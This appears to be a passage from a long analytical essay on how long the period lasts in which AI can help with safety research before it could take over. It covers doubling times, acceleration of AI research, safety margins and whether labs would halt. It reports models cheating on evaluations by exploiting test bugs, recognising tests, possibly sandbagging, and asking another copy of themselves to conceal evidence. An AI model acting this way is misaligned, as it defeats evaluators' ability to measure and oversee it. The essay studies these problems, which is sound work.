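Even if AI doesn't skip the window, developers may have too little time inside it to do what their plan requires. That time depends on how wide the window is and how fast AI improves. Researchers have measured the speed several times, with conflicting results, but they haven't measured the width.

### From doublings to months

An AI's time horizon is the easiest capability measure to convert into months. It is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the AI completes at a given success rate. An AI that succeeds half the time at tasks that take an expert an hour has a 50% time horizon of one hour. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, has found that time horizons grow roughly exponentially, so we can count how often they double.

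Suppose the window spans *d* doublings and each takes *D* months. If developers keep building stronger AI throughout, the window lasts

*T* = *d* × *D*.

Three doublings multiply the time horizon by eight, which would take an AI from tasks that need a week of human work to tasks that need eight weeks. Six doublings multiply it by 64, from a week to more than a year. I use these widths only to show how the calculation works. No source establishes that the window has either width or that its edges lie at any particular time horizon.

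| Time per doubling | Three doublings | Six doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 21 months | 42 months |
| 4 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 89 days | about 9 months | about 18 months |
| 4 months at first, then 20% less each time | just under 10 months | about 15 months |

In the last row, each doubling takes a fraction *r* = 0.8 of the time the last one took, so the first three take 4, 3.2 and 2.56 months. The total time for *d* doublings is *D*(1 − *r*^*d*)/(1 − *r*), where *D* is the length of the first. This acceleration shortens the time to cross the narrower window by only about two months, but the wider one by more than nine. The formula would fit even a thousand doublings into 20 months, so real progress could follow it only for a while.

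Whether nine months would be enough depends on how developers hope to leave the window. Greenblatt once wanted three years or more for a handoff, which would fit only in the window of six doublings at seven months each. He later thought a one-month lead might be enough, and that would fit in any of the windows. A critic who calculates that the window will be short must therefore also ask what the plan needs the time for.

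### Rival doubling times

METR (2026) published three doubling times in January, which differ mainly in where the trend starts. Time horizons doubled every 196 days counting from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. Measured capabilities would cross a given window more than twice as fast at the rate counted from 2024 as at the rate counted from 2019. But the estimate from 2024 is based on the shortest period of data, and METR gave no uncertainty range for it. The range for the estimate from 2023 was 107 to 161 days.

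The measured speed also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. That would shorten a window of three doublings by two months, even though the AIs had not changed. METR thinks the new collection is better but probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used METR's data to estimate in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the time horizon for an 80% success rate had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview included. The stricter success rate probably explains little of the gap between these estimates and METR's 89 days, because METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar.

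AISI also measures time horizons for hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that they doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially beat both trends. A laboratory that expected three doublings would have allowed 24 months for them based on the November estimate and 14 based on the February one, and by May even 14 months might have seemed too long. AISI fits an exponential curve to its results but calls it "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

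A single doubling time would work for the whole window only if every ability advanced together. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and most real work is much messier than the tasks it used. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI's time horizon on messy safety research is a tenth of its time horizon on hacking. It would then reach any given time horizon in research about 3.3 doublings after it did in hacking, or just over 13 months at four months per doubling. If the lower edge of the window depends on research and the upper edge on hacking, that delay would eliminate a window that looked three doublings wide on a single scale.

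### Smooth indexes and sudden scores

Doubling times describe an average pace, which could hide large jumps. One way to look for jumps is to combine many tests into a single scale, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 on this scale when it came out in March 2023. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

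The two largest steps between consecutive records were about six points each, and both came in late 2024. One was from OpenAI's o1-mini in September to its o1 in December. These were among the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the record has since risen by 14 points a year, so a six-point step equals about five months of progress at that rate. Under the step-size model from the discussion of sharp left turns, AI could have skipped a window on this scale only if the window was narrower than about six points.

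Scores on a different test rose much more suddenly. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation (no relation to the Alignment Research Center), puts an AI in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI scored about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under comparable conditions.

AISI saw something similar in its simulated cyberattacks. No model had completed the one called Cooling Tower until a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts. AISI had already reported on an earlier version, so capabilities can jump notably between versions of the same model, and developers who test only the first version could miss the change.

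An index can rise smoothly despite these jumps. Suppose an index is the plain average of 40 tests. If an AI goes from 0% to 100% on one test and stays the same on the others, the average rises by only 2.5 points. Jumps on different tests at different times can add up to a steady rise. Epoch combines its tests in a more complicated way, but a single test still counts for only part of the result.

A jump in a score may also come from a steady improvement in ability. Suppose every puzzle in a test requires an ability between 48 and 52 on some scale, and AI starts at zero and improves by two points a month. It will solve none of the puzzles for two years, then come to solve all of them within two months. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 could be partly of this kind, so it doesn't prove that the underlying ability jumped.

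Neither the game scores nor the index measures how close an AI is to being able to disempower humanity, which also depends on people's defences. Game scores could rise suddenly while that ability barely changes, and a small rise in the index could include the one skill an AI still needed to take over. Anyone using these results in a story about skipping the window has to explain how the skill that jumped would help an AI take over.

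High scores are also a poor guide to the lower edge of the window. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on its index. Ordinary work at a research organisation is also easier to judge than much of the safety research a limited plan requires.

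### When AI speeds up its own development

The pace has already increased at least once. Epoch AI found that its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincided with laboratories developing reasoning models and relying more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. A new training method can speed up progress without causing it to keep accelerating.

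AI that helps with AI research might have a more lasting effect, because each improvement could bring the next one sooner. That depends on how quickly research gets harder. If each doubling of the time horizon takes 20% more research than the last, but better AI lets researchers do 50% more in a month, the next doubling takes 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8 times as long, which is the 20% reduction in the table. If each doubling instead takes 50% more research and better AI lets researchers do only 20% more, the next doubling takes 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25 times as long, and progress slows even though AI is helping.

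The most detailed evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company from August to October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 people. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

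METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, if the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier rate.

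Anthropic's public estimates had been lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of an August document from the company described a large speed-up from AI that less than doubled the pace of its research. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just below two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

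According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's capabilities and safety. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) A later card for the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. These estimates are close enough that the dispute is mostly about whether the total has reached two, and nobody can measure it that precisely.

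Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports several doubts METR had about its result. The index might exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. Progress in the earlier period might also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. METR added that it might be underestimating the acceleration if AI comes to automate more of the research.

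Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that different ways of analysing the index give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. The estimate is 1.4 times when every developer's models are included. This could mean that Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals, but METR also considered that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

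Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company would speed up much less if staff still had to wait for experiments to finish. Suppose half of a project's time goes to work that AI makes 12 times faster and the other half to waiting. The project then takes 0.5/12 + 0.5, or about 54%, of the original time, so it goes less than twice as fast.

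Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that this makes METR's work harder to check. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. The doubling is therefore a plausible estimate by independent investigators, but it is much less secure than one that other researchers could reproduce.

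It is even less certain that the pace will keep increasing. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in this conclusion. People at Anthropic told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that AI would soon do more by itself.

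### What a faster pace does to the window

A window that would have lasted 12 months at the earlier pace lasts six months if developers now move through it twice as fast. It lasts about nine months at 1.3 times the earlier pace and four months at three times. These conversions are rough because METR measured the speed-up on an index, not in doublings of task length.

Losing half the time would matter less if safety research also went twice as fast, since people could then do 12 months of it in six. But AI agents have so far been much better at research with a measurable score to improve than at open questions. If AI doubles the speed of capabilities work but makes the necessary safety research only 20% faster, developers get the equivalent of about seven months of safety research before the window closes, instead of 12. Carlsmith's worry that useful safety abilities may arrive late therefore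 applies even when the window is long enough in calendar time.

Governments and critics who follow only public models may also think the window lies ahead when a laboratory's models have already entered it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three recent unreleased models. One of them had finished training in July, about three months before METR's visit ended. At four months per doubling, the time horizon grows by nearly 70% in three months.

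Careful assessment also takes time. METR's visit lasted 78 days, and if AI time horizons double every 89 days, they would grow by more than 80% in that time. If the window spans only a few doublings, developers can't wait for an investigation that long before deciding what to do about each new model.

### What a smooth record can show

Defenders of limited plans might argue that AI has improved steadily for years, so a sudden leap is unlikely. This argument is stronger against some stories than others. Suppose a critic says that a leap could happen at any time, with a 10% chance each year. The chance of seeing no leap in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra would then be 0.9^3.5, or about 69%. Someone who started out thinking this story and steady progress equally likely should lower the story's probability only from 50% to about 41%.

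The record is no evidence against a critic who predicts steady progress until AI can do open-ended research by itself, and a leap after that. Both sides expected the index to look smooth so far. A much longer record would have the same problem. After 20 small steps, the chance that the next would be the largest yet would be only 1 in 21 if nothing distinguished it from the others. But the critic thinks something does, because AI will have a new ability by then.

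Past trends are more informative about causes that researchers have already observed. Reasoning was a new training method that greatly improved AI, and the record on Epoch's index rose by about six points at a time. A critic who says the next new method will produce a leap ten times larger should explain what would be different about it. If METR is right, AI already does enough of Anthropic's research to have sped up progress, but so far the result looks like a steeper trend, not one enormous step. This is some evidence against stories in which AI assistance alone causes a leap.

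Steady progress so far doesn't count much against stories in which the leap comes only when AI no longer needs human researchers. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Todd's dates could easily be wrong, but he gets them by assuming that the trend continues. Anyone who relies on steady progress to dismiss a leap should therefore also expect AI to reach, perhaps quite soon, the stage at which these stories predict one.

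## Recognising the upper edge and stopping there

If AI could soon reach the upper edge of the window, developers have to notice and stop. If they miss the edge, or see it and carry on, they will be using the plan on systems it excluded. They can then no longer dismiss a failure story about a superhuman model as outside the plan's range, because they are building such a model.

To stop in time, developers need a way to measure how close a model is to the upper edge, and a threshold far enough below it to allow for mistakes. Somebody must have the authority to halt work at that threshold and be willing to use it. Competitors have to stop as well, or one of them will cross the edge instead.

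### Measuring a model that cheats

METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it also caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). Sol exploited bugs in the tests or used methods that the tasks ruled out, and the result depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

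| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, that is about a year and a half of progress. The lowest estimate would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

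METR still had to judge how dangerous Sol might be. Based on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it concluded that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models in software and research, and that Sol could not fully automate AI research. That was probably the best METR could do, but developers can't use the trend to rule out a sudden jump, which is what they most need a test to detect.

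How developers should count cheating may depend on which edge they are looking for. When they look for the lower edge, they should count it as failure, because a model that fakes its results doesn't help with safety research. Near the upper edge, they should worry about a model that is good at finding flaws in the systems around it. If they simply mark its cheating as failure, they could underestimate that ability.

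### Models that recognise a test

Developers also learn less from a test if the model detects that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming, and OpenAI reported that models were becoming more aware of being evaluated. METR also saw Sol reason about its test environment. A scheming model could use this awareness to behave well during tests or appear weaker than it is.

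One possible check is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor. This removes some of the evidence developers would want as their models approach the edge.

METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, because if OpenAI could catch this, it would probably also catch more worrying behaviour, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. Some of the incidents OpenAI shared already involved attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. A clean record could therefore mean that a model is safe or that it hides its misbehaviour well, and METR says outsiders can't tell which without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

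In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a series of capability thresholds, the first being the ability to monitor models. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems. They suggested setting common benchmarks using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, among other measures. At a perplexity of 8, the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely ones.

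Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and a model can't easily improve its score by cheating. But UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes scores hard to compare. Because perplexity is an average over a lot of text, a model could also become much better at hacking while its score barely changed, so developers would still need separate tests for the abilities they fear.

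### How far below the edge to stop

After AI agents took unauthorised actions in the summer of 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had gone months without noticing a related problem in training. Developers who take that long to discover they have reached the upper edge may already have a stronger model.

We can estimate how large a safety margin this requires. Suppose capability doubles every *D* months. Developers need *t* months to test a model and decide what to do, and they might underestimate it by *e* doublings. If they keep building stronger models in the meantime, they need a threshold at least

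*m* = *t*/*D* + *e*

doublings below the upper edge.

If the doubling time is four months, and testing takes three months and the decision one, the delay alone requires a margin of one doubling. Measurement error adds about 1.8 doublings if we use METR's usual estimate for Sol, which was 11.3 hours with an upper limit of 40. The total margin is then about 2.8 doublings.

Developers would have to stop after about three weeks if the window were three doublings wide, or after nearly 13 months if it were six. If they instead allowed for the possibility that Sol's true time horizon was 270 hours, the margin would be about 5.6 doublings, which would use up the narrower window and leave less than two months of the wider one.

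These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a window can be much wider than the part developers can safely use. Large steps between models shrink the safe part further, because a developer who stops only after seeing a model above the threshold has already built that model. The margin therefore also has to cover the largest step the developer might take.

Better tests would reduce *e*, and faster decisions would reduce *t*. Developers could also refuse to build anything stronger until they have the results, which would remove the first term for their own models. Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help make future models more capable. Its chief executive, Dario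 Amodei, also wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

METR spent 78 days on its investigation of Anthropic, so the longer waiting period might be enough for a similar study, but 14 days would be too short. During either wait, researchers could keep using older models to improve AI, so capability would still grow, though perhaps more slowly.

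### Who can order a halt

In his comments on Carlsmith's essay, Wentworth also asked who would keep track of the risk, how the information would reach the people making decisions, and why they would act on it. A laboratory that claims it will stop needs answers to all three questions.

At present, the laboratories largely decide for themselves. METR needed OpenAI's approval before it could publish its report on Sol. METR says it did not change its conclusions and that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information. But it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information.

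Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of how Amodei would find this out or why he would then stop. Both doubts seem reasonable, because a company under commercial pressure might interpret unclear test results favourably, and a scheming AI would try to give it a reason to do so.

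Independent evaluators working inside AI companies could help. Anthropic promised to let them work there with employee-like access, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Mowshowitz thinks this is an excellent commitment but says the evaluators are not getting everything the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Even with full access, an evaluator who spots a dangerous model still needs someone with the power to stop the work.

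Amodei wants government regulators to be able to block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds if developers lack matching safeguards, La Nación reports. He would let the regulators choose the thresholds. OpenAI has not explained what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to UA.News. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet proposed a specific level of capability at which somebody else could make it stop.

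### What laboratories did in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, which weakens the claim that developers will stop at the upper edge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This exempts Anthropic in a close race, when people would most need it to keep such a promise.

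Yet by the summer, laboratories were pausing work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release while it improved its safeguards. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that the company was also still holding back its largest planned training run. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. After internal safety tests, it then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

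These decisions delayed the companies and probably cost them money, so laboratories do sometimes stop. But OpenAI and Anthropic chose for themselves when to start again. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same month it rated the model Critical in cybersecurity, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The companies have shown that they will slow down while they improve their safeguards, but not that they would stay stopped if they couldn't make those safeguards good enough.

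Anthropic's next pause was a precaution. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that it would give Anthropic time to improve alignment and protect its models from theft. Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and safety, according to La Nación. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

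Six weeks would lengthen a 12-month window by about 12%. The real gain is smaller because, according to UA.News, Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which will make up for part of the delay. Amodei has said he would extend the delay if he were dissatisfied with progress in January.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the pause. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day when pretraining starts. Anthropic had told investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. The blogger takes this as evidence of a real delay, since lying in a prospectus carries legal risk. But he notes that Anthropic kept releasing products and alone decides when it is ready to resume.

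Commenters on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) had similar doubts. One wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have used its computing power for later stages of training anyway. Another thought that someone inside the company would speak out if the pause were fake. A third expected Amodei to keep his word unless superintelligence was only a few months away. The stopping claim concerns exactly those months, so this is little comfort to anyone relying on it.

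### A rival two months behind

Suppose a careful laboratory reaches its threshold and wants to spend a year using its AIs for alignment research before it builds anything stronger. A less careful rival is two months behind and keeps going, so the laboratory has only two months before the rival overtakes it. Even with accurate tests and good intentions, it must either cross the edge before it is ready or let the rival cross first.

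Defenders of control can reply that they only claimed to prevent most of the harm that roughly human-level schemers could do directly. That reply protects their claim about those systems, but it doesn't give the first laboratory the ten months it lacks.

Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, explained why a company that takes the danger seriously might still refuse to stop alone. If it thinks the chance of things going well is 80% if it moves fast but only 60% if somebody else does, stopping alone looks like a bad bet. Dearnaley was defending Anthropic's position, but the same reasoning could lead a conscientious company to knowingly cross the upper edge.

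The calculation changes if one company's decision to stop might persuade the others. Say a joint halt would give a 90% chance of a good outcome, and stopping first would bring one about with probability *q*. Stopping is then the better choice if

0.9*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) > 0.8,

which means that *q* has to be more than two thirds. A company that expects its rivals to ignore it will not take that chance. It might agree to a conditional halt instead, in which each company stops only if the others do and everyone can check. A laboratory's report summarised by Fudan University recommends a pause of this kind, because a company that stopped alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims.

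Many people inside the laboratories want this option. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in the summer of 2026. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, because none existed. They did not ask for a pause, and they disagreed about using the tools. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis.

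Amodei followed in September with a plan under which companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek wider agreements with countries such as China. Altman and Elon Musk also said that development should slow down. Boston 25 News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* lists competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, according to UA.News.

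American antitrust law may also hinder a joint slowdown. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat one as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which the law may forbid. Existing exemptions give only partial protection. Governments could remove this obstacle by requiring every developer to slow down. In its November statement, OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards.

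### When to use restraint

Carlsmith argues that if developers can hold back for only a limited time, they should use much of that time inside the window. An earlier pause mostly gives time for human research, and during a later one developers would be living with AIs that could already take over. Inside the window, they can get a great deal of safety research out of AI. For example, if AI made that research five times faster, a two-month pause would yield as much as ten months of human work. This partly answers the racing objection, since developers gain more from a short lead if they use it well.

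In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives a similar reason for not having slowed down in 2023. He thinks the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, and compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls current models a "gold mine of insight" and believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

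But Carlsmith also doubts that slowing down early leaves developers less able to slow down later. It may make slowing down again easier, because people will have practised working together, begun to build the necessary infrastructure and made new policies seem possible. He thinks we should be sceptical of anyone who races to the brink and promises to stop at the last second. They may stop too late or not at all, and the race will have built momentum.

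He also credits Catherine Brewer with the point that people may find it hard to tell when they are in the sweet spot. This is another reason not to leave all the restraint until the end. If developers can misjudge a model by several doublings, they may decide to stop only after the last safe moment has passed.

The events of 2026 don't show whether restraint gets easier with practice. Anthropic weakened its pledge in February and voluntarily delayed a model in November. The delay might be a sign that slowing down is becoming more normal. It might also have been manageable because it was short and the company was doing well. We would learn more if a laboratory held back while a rival was about to overtake it.

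Carlsmith admits that a long halt would limit how much AIs could help, because safety researchers could use only the models they already had. If developers need a wide safety margin, those models will be weaker still, and may not be good enough to finish the research the developers stopped for.
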